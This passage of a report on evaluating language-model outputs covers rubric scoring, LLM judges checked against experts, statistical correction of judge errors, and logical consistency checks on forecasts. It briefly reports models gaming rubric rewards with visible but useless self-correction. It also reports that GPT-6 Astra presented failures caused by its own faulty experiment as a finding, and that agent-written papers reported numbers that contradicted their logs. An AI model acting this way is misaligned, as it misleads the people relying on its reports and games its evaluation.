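Two graders who agree on all five verdicts could still report scores of 75% under Rubric A and 0% under Rubric B, because only Rubric A lets good advice on other points make up for the missing instruction. Rubric A is reasonable if a doctor will correct the answer before anyone uses it, but Rubric B is better if a relative will act on the answer without checking with anyone.

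The choice of scoring rule also affects how much a consistency method seems to help. If the method led the model to add "take her to hospital now", the score would rise by 25 points under rubric A and by 100 under rubric B. If the method led it to drop the warning about ibuprofen, the score would fall by 20 points under rubric A and stay at zero under rubric B. Researchers should therefore choose the scoring rule before seeing any results.

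Medical benchmarks differ in the same way. OpenAI's HealthBench combines criteria with weights from −10 to +10 points, much like rubric A (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark for medical models, uses a threshold instead, so credit on some criteria cannot fully offset failures on others. One type of failure it lists is omitting warning signs or the conditions for seeking emergency care.

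### Rubrics for unsolved research problems

Nobody can write an answer key for a question whose answer is unknown, but an expert may still know what a good attempt would have to include. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to set the conditions each follow-up would have to meet. An AI agent then received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, and had to run the experiments and write the new paper.

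Claude Opus 5 drafted the instructions and rubrics, and the scientists corrected them line by line. The researchers published all 112 edits, sorted by type. Some were small but technical, such as one that specified the exact shape of a mathematical cutoff that the draft had described only as "smooth".

The hierarchical rubrics break each broad condition into smaller ones until a judge can assess each one separately. One rubric covers integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper match the experiment logs. The other covers completeness (whether the agent delivered all the required files and records) and sufficiency (whether the results meet the scientist's standard).

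Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. On integrity alone, 114 failed, most often because the paper did not match its code or reported numbers that contradicted the evidence. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 97.8% of the integrity criteria and 83.6% of the others. How good this looks depends on how many criteria a paper has to meet in order to pass:

| Condition | GPT-6 Astra's papers that met at least 90% of criteria | Papers that met all criteria |
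|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 86.7% | 73.3% |
| Completeness | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Sufficiency | 26.7% | 0% |

Counting only perfect papers would miss almost any improvement here, because every agent would score zero with or without the method. The average share of criteria met is more sensitive, but it can rise while every paper remains unusable, so it makes sense to report both.

To check the grading, the researchers asked the scientists to comment on three anonymous papers for each problem. The rubrics covered all 41 comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal, and the judge agreed with the scientist on every one. They covered 94% of the 133 comments on major weaknesses, and the judge agreed with 83% of those covered. They covered 75% of the 73 comments on scientific quality and impact, and the judge agreed with 64% of those covered. The rubrics therefore worked best on whether a paper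 had achieved its goal, which is the question they were written for. Because the check started from the scientists' criticisms, it mainly measures how often the judge caught faults that a scientist had seen, and gives little idea of how often the judge would fail work that a scientist would accept.

A rubric can miss weaknesses in a paper's argument. In one case, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge gave the paper good marks on this point because it compared its method with several earlier ones. Both descriptions were accurate, but only the scientist had assessed whether the comparisons supported the argument.

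The researchers also had two language models each grade the same 52 papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Yet Opus was more consistent on individual criteria, both on the completeness and sufficiency rubric (94.9% vs. 89.7% for Astra) and on integrity (92.7% vs. 87.6%). When a paper must meet every criterion, one changed verdict can change its grade, and Opus's changes were more often on criteria that decided the grade. For the main results, the researchers used GPT-6 Astra and counted a criterion as met only if Astra marked it as met in at least three of four gradings.

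### Grading each step

Readers who rely on an argument as well as its conclusion need to know whether each step is sound. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Xie, Zhao and colleagues checked how well the final answer indicates whether the steps are right. They graded every step in 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen3-8B, a small model. Half of the 388 solutions with a right final answer contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of the steps in the 388 solutions were wrong. In the solutions with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. Eighteen of those solutions had no wrong steps, which suggests either that they were unfinished or that there were grading errors.

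A high rubric score does not guarantee a right answer either. An earlier training method, Rubrics as Rewards, combines the verdicts on all criteria into one score for the whole solution and trains the model to raise that score. The model can do so by visibly checking and correcting its work, even if the answer does not improve. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 48.1% of the trained model's attempts got stuck in repeated self-correction, and many never finished.

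Xie and colleagues changed the rubric and how training used it. GPT-5 solved each problem several times, then compared its right and wrong solutions to write three kinds of criteria: standard steps, known errors, and useful extras such as checking the result another way. A judge linked each criterion to a particular step, and training rewarded that step separately from the final answer. This cut the share of attempts stuck in self-correction to 26.5%. The share with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. Average accuracy across six sets of mathematics problems was 3.57 percentage points higher than with the earlier method for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points higher for a 32-billion-parameter model.

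Anyone planning to use a rubric on open-ended tasks can first check for the same problem by writing similar rubrics for some short-answer problems that have an answer key. Solutions with higher rubric scores should be correct more often. If they aren't, the scores probably reflect how careful the work looks.

Step grading is harder with a report on a footbridge than with a mathematics solution. Xie and colleagues told their models to number the steps, but a report may spread one inference over several paragraphs. Two engineers may also reach the same sound conclusion through different steps. Graders should therefore check whether each step follows from the evidence, rather than whether the steps match an expected sequence.

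### Comparing two answers

Some experts can recognise good work more easily than they can describe it, but they can still compare two answers and choose the better one. These comparisons only rank the answers, so even if graders prefer the answers of a model trained for consistency 60% of the time, both it and the original model may still be wrong on most questions. Preferences also mix correctness with clarity, length and tone, so it helps to ask graders separately which answer is more accurate and which is better written.

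Results are easier to interpret when a model's work is compared with a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which covers freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. This standard is demanding, and improvements that fall short of it earn no credit, so a consistency method could remove many errors from an agent's work without changing its score.

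### Grading by hand

Experts who grade by hand can notice faults that no criterion mentions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Its researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. They warn that the models may have met mainly the easier criteria, so a score of 65% does not mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job.

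In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher could see that the experiment was faulty, but a rubric that checked only whether the report drew conclusions from its data would have passed it.

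A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so ranking high on benchmarks did not mean a model could do this work unaided. But the test covered a few kinds of task at one organisation, and the result may partly reflect the choice of tasks or Epoch's own preferences.

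The main drawback of expert grading is the time and money it takes. In several of RAND's tests, automated grading with a single rubric was at least as accurate as grading by non-experts, and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. A practical compromise is to have experts grade a random sample and grade the rest automatically. The sample should include answers from every system, and the experts should not know which system wrote each answer.

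### When experts disagree

Expert grades are an imperfect standard because experts disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. HealthBench includes 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, each on whether one answer met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Their paper also cites studies of breast biopsies in which pathologists agreed with the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on borderline samples. Pathologists who looked at the same borderline sample twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a page of research notes, reports 71% agreement between experts who assessed complex professional work and 66% between experts and an automated grader.

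Disagreement between physicians limits how precisely anyone can validate a judge. Nearly all HealthBench cases have two graders, so when physicians disagree, the judge's verdict can usually match only one of them. The best possible judge would agree with a randomly chosen physician about 89% of the time (the 77.5% of cases where physicians agree, plus half of the 22.5% where they don't). A judge that reaches 86% may be almost perfect, and nobody can tell from the physicians' verdicts which of its remaining disagreements are mistakes.

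Raw agreement can also be misleading when most answers pass. In HealthBench, 77% of the verdicts are "met", so a judge that passed everything would agree with the physicians 77% of the time. Benchmarks therefore often use macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{2}\left(F1_{\text{met}} + F1_{\text{not met}}\right), \qquad F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

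For each verdict $c$, $TP_c$ counts the cases where the judge and the physician both gave it, $FP_c$ those where only the judge did, and $FN_c$ those where only the physician did. The judge that passed everything would score only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which does not mean it was right 71% of the time. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the topic, so GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as much as they agreed with each other.

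Comparing an automated grader with human graders is more informative when there are more human graders. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians independently graded 159 answers. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided the cases where those two disagreed. They accepted the automated grader if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is lenient because a smaller sample widens the interval, which makes the condition easier to meet.

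Disagreement between graders can also affect the comparison between a model with a consistency method and one without it. Using many questions mostly averages out random differences between graders, but not preferences they share. For example, if a method makes answers more cautious, a panel of cautious experts will favour it however many questions they grade. Reporting the gain separately for each grader would show whether it depends on who is grading.

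### Unclear criteria and defensible differences

Experts may disagree because a criterion or question is unclear, or because several answers are defensible. HealthBench offers some evidence that unclear questions matter more. Physicians had separately labelled its questions by type of uncertainty. Disagreement was 28.0% on questions with missing context or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.4% on questions where the uncertainty was purely medical and 13.2% on questions with no uncertainty. Medical uncertainty may have made little difference because physicians can agree that a good answer should acknowledge mixed evidence.

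Clearer questions would remove only part of the disagreement, since these labels explained about 3% of the variation in it. Strict or lenient graders weren't the main cause either, because removing the verdicts of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of the rest to the details of each case, and point out that 81.8% of the variation in verdicts remained after they accounted for the physician and the criterion. That figure overstates the problem because their model did not separate good answers from bad ones, so much of the remaining variation may come from answers that deserved different verdicts.

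To find the cause of a disagreement, researchers can ask each expert to explain the verdict in a sentence. Suppose a criterion requires a report on the footbridge to recommend "prompt" repairs. One engineer passes a report that allows six months, and another fails it because she took "prompt" to mean within weeks. Since the criterion is unclear, the researchers should give a deadline, or add the facts needed to work one out, and have new graders grade the report. If the new graders agree, the original wording caused the disagreement.

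Suppose the engineers agree on what the criterion means and what condition the bridge is in, but one would close it immediately and the other would keep it open with weekly inspections. If neither changes their mind after reading the other's reasons, both answers are probably defensible. The rubric should then accept either recommendation and check whether the report supports it, for example by estimating the danger and stating what would change the advice. It also helps to have the same experts regrade some answers a few weeks later, because an expert who reverses a verdict without a new reason may not have had a firm view.

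## Checking the judge and correcting for its errors

A judge can fail good answers and pass bad ones. If researchers know how often it makes each error, they can estimate the share of good answers from the share it passes. But a judge's error rates can differ between systems, so a judge that works well on a model's original answers may be less accurate after a consistency method changes how the model writes.

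### Comparing the judge with experts

To validate a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with experts' grades on a random sample of answers from every system. The experts should not know which system wrote an answer or how the judge graded it. The researchers then calculate the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers it fails). An answer counts as good if the experts passed it, so the experts' mistakes affect both figures.

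Suppose that experts grade 200 reports on footbridges and pass half of them:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Experts fail | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.80. It agrees with the experts on 170 of the 200 reports, or 85%, but a judge that passed reports at random would also agree with them fairly often. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

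$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge passes 55% of the reports and the experts pass 50%, so $p_e$ = 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.70. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Kappa also depends on the share of reports that are good. If 180 of the 200 reports were good and the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity, raw agreement would rise to 89%, but kappa would fall to 0.53. A judge can therefore seem to get worse just because the model it grades has improved. Reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside kappa avoids this confusion.

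A sample with only 20 bad reports also gives a poor estimate of specificity, with a 95% interval of about 18 percentage points to either side. Experts can narrow this interval by grading more reports chosen at random. If they added only reports that the judge had failed, the judge's specificity would look too high and its sensitivity too low, unless the analysis reweighted the sample.

The validation should also test the verdict that the comparison will use, because a judge that agrees with experts on nearly every criterion can still fail many good answers. Suppose an answer must meet all ten criteria in a rubric, and the judge recognises a met criterion 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will pass only 74% of the answers that meet all ten ($0.97^{10}$).

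### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

Researchers often check a judge by having it grade the same answers several times. This measures how consistent its verdicts are, but it is only weak evidence that they are right.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, measured both a judge's consistency across repeated gradings and its agreement with humans. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about software five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. Kappa between its repeated gradings was 0.983. In a separate comparison with 200 human gradings, kappa was 0.88 for Opus 4.5, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. Agreement with humans was good, but well below Opus 4.5's agreement with itself. The human comparison used only answers written by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two of the three judges, so it does not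 show how well the judges grade answers from other models.

How consistently a judge repeats its verdicts depends on the rubric as well as the judge. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had two models write rubrics for fixes to software bugs. GPT-5 then graded 100 criteria from each model five times. Its verdict changed at least once on 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a smaller model. The researchers attribute the difference to stronger models writing better rubrics, but with only 100 criteria per model, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. To measure accuracy, which the repeat test did not, they compared rubric scores with the results of running each project's tests. With Sonnet's rubrics, a working fix scored higher than a failing one about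 89% of the time.

A judge's consistency can be almost unrelated to its reliability. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same answers.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with human average | Average excess over human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
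| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The judge that gave the same scores more often when rerun matched the human scores less closely. Disagreement among the human raters cannot explain this, since the average correlation between two raters was 0.967, which is unusually high. However, the judges were old, small models and the answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model, so the correlations are little evidence of how well current judges would score good answers.

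Stronger models also make stable errors. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put questions about finance to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, changing the wording, the order of the options or other details. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% came from cases where the model answered nearly all the versions the same way. In 78% of those cases, it gave the same wrong answer to every version. Discarding the inconsistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, so checking consistency helped identify errors, but most of them would have remained. Despite the paper's title, the models were answering questions, not grading other models' answers, so the experiment did not test whether judges make stable errors as often.

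### What more judges can repair

Taking a majority vote over several runs removes some of the random error in a judge's verdicts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. Voting can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

A different judge might correct it. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 cases, each asking whether a research report or the record of a coding agent's work met one criterion. Two groups of people labelled every case independently, with a kappa of 0.81, and then settled their disagreements. The best judges were about as accurate as a single group of people. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for people. On coding, GPT-5.4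 reached 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for people. The researchers had removed criteria that were ambiguous or depended on taste, so these figures probably overstate how well the judges would do on rubrics that include such criteria.

The strongest judges made different errors. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient. The average overlap between these three judges' errors was only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding, which is still probably more than chance. If two judges each erred independently on 10% of cases, both would be wrong on about 5% of the cases that either got wrong.

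Shared errors limit how accurate a panel of judges can be. Suppose three judges are each wrong on about 10% of answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 2.8% of answers. If half of each judge's errors are on answers that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on about 5.8%. Adding more judges with the same shared errors cannot reduce this below 5%.

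Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined whether very different kinds of judge make the same errors. They compared three ordinary language models with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. From each of seven sets of human ratings, they took the 12 rating-scale errors that Jev made with the most confidence, 84 in total. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases. The expected figure, based on how often they gave the same wrong answer in similar cases, was 50.3%. For a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

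Some of these errors may be defensible verdicts. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 cases, and they disagreed on 62 of those. The judges might also have lacked conventions that the human raters knew but the written criteria omitted. This may be why the judges in this study erred together much more often than those of Peng and colleagues, who had removed unclear criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch's 96.0% figure also covers only Jev's most confident errors, and the excess over chance was smaller across all its errors.

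Combining the judges helped very little. A panel that took the median verdict did not clearly beat its most accurate member in any condition. Sending Jev's less confident verdicts to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the most favourable threshold.

Disagreement between judges is still an easy way to find answers that an expert should check. But experts should also grade a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree, because comparing judges won't reveal errors that they all make.

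### Correcting the score

Researchers can also keep the judge and correct its score. The judge passes good answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity and bad answers at a rate of one minus its specificity, so

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate:

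$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 50% of a model's answers before a consistency method and 56% after it. The corrected rates are 0.30/0.70 = 42.9% and 0.36/0.70 = 51.4%. To check the first figure, suppose 429 of 1,000 answers are good. The judge passes 386 of the good answers and 114 of the 571 bad ones, for a total of 500, which matches the 50% pass rate.

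The correction increases the gain from 6 points to 8.6. A judge with the same error rates for both systems understates the difference between them, because its mistakes make good and bad answers look more alike.

Now suppose the judge is more lenient towards the second set of answers, with a specificity of only 0.70. The corrected rate becomes 0.26/0.60 = 43.3%.

| Answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Judge passes | Corrected rate | Gain |
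|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.80 | 50% | 42.9% | |
| With the method, same error rates | 0.90 | 0.80 | 56% | 51.4% | 8.6 points |
| With the method, more lenient judge | 0.90 | 0.70 | 56% | 43.3% | 0.5 points |

Correcting for the judge's errors reduces the gain from 6 points to 0.5. If the researchers measured the judge's specificity only on the original model, they would report a gain of 8.6 points, which is less accurate than the uncorrected figure.

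### When the method changes the judge's error rates

A consistency method could easily cause a shift like this. It might remove hedges and contradictions, so that wrong answers sound more confident. It might make answers longer or more uniform in style. A judge that responds to any of these features will grade the two sets of answers differently even if both have the same number of correct answers.

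A judge's bias can also hide a real improvement. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) constructs an example in which a student adds instructions for plain writing to a system that gives users feedback, and the feedback gets shorter. On a 25-point scale, the judge scores the plain version 0.08 points lower, with an interval for the difference from −1.15 to 0.98, and the student's software reports a tie. The plain version could still be better, because the judge favours long answers.

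Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found evidence of such shifts in real systems. Three judges decided whether fixes for 250 software bugs worked. The fixes came from 35 versions of a coding agent, each running a different model or configuration, and the projects' tests provided the reference answers. On the same bugs, the judges were more likely to accept a failed fix if it came from a more capable agent, perhaps because stronger models' failures look more like real solutions. In eight of 60 comparisons between an older and a newer version, the judge's verdicts indicated a clear improvement that the test results could not confirm.

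Li also compared two customer-service agents. One judge reversed a nine-point difference between them because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored. Li expected judges to accept more failed fixes after reading the agent's closing message, but a randomised test found no such effect.

In Li's comparisons, reusing the older version's error rates to correct the newer version's score raised the average error in the estimated difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of this increase is noise, because the correction formula magnifies sampling errors. Li proves that the formula also magnifies any change in the judge's behaviour, because it divides the resulting error by sensitivity + specificity − 1. In the example above, the judge's extra leniency adds 5.7 points to the second system's observed rate, so the reused correction is wrong by 5.7 / 0.70 = 8.1 points.

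*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends correcting a score only when experts have graded answers from the system being scored, and otherwise reporting a set of possible values. If we knew only that the judge's specificity on the second set of answers was between 0.70 and 0.80, we would report a gain of 0.5 to 8.6 points.

Showing that the judge's error rates are equal across systems takes a lot of expert grading. With 100 bad answers from each system, the 95% interval for the difference between specificities of about 0.8 and 0.7 is plus or minus 12 points, so a 10-point drop, enough to erase the gain in the example, would usually not be statistically significant. Estimating the error rates separately for each system is therefore safer than relying on a test that found no difference to justify combining them.

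### How uncertain the corrected score is

Correcting a score removes bias but adds uncertainty, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. If $\theta$ is the true rate and $J$ stands for sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\text{observed rate}) + (1-\theta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{specificity}) + \theta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{sensitivity})}.$$

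Suppose the judge grades the original model's answers to 300 questions, and experts have graded 100 good and 100 bad answers from that model. The observed rate of 50% has a 95% interval of ±5.7 points, while the corrected rate of 42.9% has one of ±10.9 points. A less accurate judge widens the corrected interval much more, since at a $J$ of 0.2 the formula multiplies every error by five.

When we compare two systems, both corrected rates are uncertain. If the second system gets the same amount of expert grading and we treat the two systems' results as independent, the interval around the 0.5-point gain extends about 17 points to either side. Pairing the answers by question would narrow it somewhat. But even if the judge graded unlimited questions, uncertainty about its error rates would leave an interval of 12 points to either side.

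The experts could use the same 400 grades better by grading both systems' answers to 200 questions and comparing the grades directly, without a judge. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, as in the earlier sample-size example, the interval would be only ±4.2 points.

A method called prediction-powered inference combines the two approaches. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests a version called PPI++, which starts from the experts' average and adjusts it:

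$$\text{estimate} = \text{expert average} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's average on all answers} - \text{judge's average on the graded sample})$$

Suppose experts pass 40% of a random sample of a model's answers. The judge passes 48% of the same sample and 50% of all the answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average. The software chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate most precise, which would be about 0.7 for this judge. The estimate is then 40 + 0.7 × (50 − 48) = 41.4%. With a useless judge, $\lambda$ would be close to zero and the estimate would rely almost entirely on the experts.

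Fiedler compared these methods on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's apparent lead over Qwen with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology (true lead 4.8) | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
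| Formula, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) |
| PPI++, separate expert grades | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |

In biology, the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a $J$ of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and using one set of error rates for both models more than doubled the apparent difference. PPI++ identified the better model, but its interval did not contain the true lead. In mathematics, the judge's $J$ did not differ significantly between the models, but using one set of error rates produced a false lead of 8.9 points for Qwen.

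PPI++ may add little when the two systems being compared are similar. With reference answers for 80 tasks, Li found that adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the confidence interval for the difference between two versions of a system by just 5%. Two versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so few tasks reveal a difference, and the judge's errors obscure some of those. Testing a model before and after applying a consistency method also compares two versions, so the main result should come from expert grades of both versions' answers to the same questions. The judge is more useful for choosing among many early variants of a method, where a moderate error matters less.

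### What to report

Fiedler advises papers that use a judge to state whether their scores are raw or corrected and, if corrected, by which method. They should also report the number of expert-graded answers, whether those answers came from every system, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each system, with intervals. Papers that compare systems should also report the difference in $J$ between them.

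The interval around the final result should reflect uncertainty in both the expert-graded sample and the test questions. Fiedler uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from both, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Each draw has to keep both systems' answers to a question together. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for a single system's interval and a way to divide the expert grading between good and bad answers to make that interval as narrow as possible. When most answers are bad, errors in specificity matter more, so it helps to grade more of the bad ones.

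Papers should also name the exact version of the judge, since an update could change its error rates. Having the judge regrade a fixed set of expert-graded answers will reveal such an update. But Li points out that this cannot reveal a change in error rates caused by the new system's answers, because the fixed set does not include them. If $J$ is low or differs clearly between the systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

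## Logical consistency checks on forecasting questions

Forecasting takes unstructured reasoning, but its answers are probabilities, which have to obey exact laws. Estimating the chance that a government will fall this year, for example, may take polls, history and knowledge of the people involved. Researchers can therefore check forecasts on real-world questions for logical consistency and, once the outcomes are known, find out whether the more consistent forecasts were also more accurate.

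In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) put 380 forecasting questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in 1,220 versions and scored each violation of logical consistency from 0 to 1. GPT-4's violations scored above 0.2 on 10.9% of pairs made up of a question and its negation, and on 58.8% of checks of Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A. Because the events had not yet happened, the test could not show whether more consistent forecasts were also more accurate.

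In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) added the outcomes of the forecasting questions to the analysis and tested whether making a forecaster more consistent makes it more accurate.

### From base questions to scores

The study had five steps:

1. Collect base questions with known outcomes. The researchers took 242 from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and used 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All were settled between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.
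2. Have GPT-4o turn them into groups of related questions, such as a question and its negation, or two events, both events together, and one event given the other.
3. Filter the groups. One model scored how sensible each combination was, to exclude questions such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows. Another check rejected groups without the intended logical relation.
4. Put each question to the forecaster in a separate query, so that it cannot see the related ones.
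5. Score each group for consistency and the forecasts on the base questions for accuracy.

The accuracy measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Because language models wrote and checked the groups of questions, some apparent contradictions may come from faulty questions. If the "negation" of a question leaves out one possible outcome, forecasts of 0.5 for the question and 0.4 for its negation could both be right.

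Each of the ten checks is a law of probability. The table shows five of them, with invented forecasts that break each one.

| Check | Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | Law passes by June 0.4, by December 0.3 |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of the two | A 0.7, B 0.6, both 0.1 |
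| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | A 0.5, B given A 0.6, both 0.4 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of B | A given B 0.8, A given not B 0.4, B 0.5, A 0.5 |

The other five cover paraphrases, combinations with "or" and a longer chain of conditions.

### The arbitrage measure

To compare ten different checks in a common unit, Paleka and colleagues treat each forecast as a price and score inconsistency as the largest profit a trader could guarantee by dealing with a simulated bookmaker. The trader can move the price of any question. Moving it from $p_0$ to $p'$ earns $\ln(p'/p_0)$ if the event happens and $\ln\big((1-p')/(1-p_0)\big)$ if it does not, and either amount can be negative. When forecasts contradict each other, the trader can choose new prices that make a profit whatever happens.

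For a question with forecast $p$ and its negation with forecast $q$, the score is

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give $-2\ln(0.447 + 0.548) \approx 0.01$. Whether or not the event happens, the trader earns this by lowering the first price from 0.50 to about 0.45 and the second from 0.60 to about 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first question and gains 0.1166 on the second. If it does not, the trader gains 0.0962 on the first and loses 0.0861 on the second.

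Paleka and colleagues set the failure threshold at 0.01 for every check, so this pair barely fails. The same gap scores higher when forecasts are near certainty. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to 0.1 less than 1, but they score 0.057, because the difference between 11% and 1% matters more to a gambler than the difference between 50% and 40%.

A second measure, which the paper calls "frequentist", compares each violation with the random error of a forecaster that estimates probabilities from a fixed number of simulations.

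### More accurate forecasters were more consistent

The researchers tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, most of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. None could search the web. Even o1-mini, which was trained to reason, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting websites.

The table shows the correlation across forecasters between inconsistency on the arbitrage measure and Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

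| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

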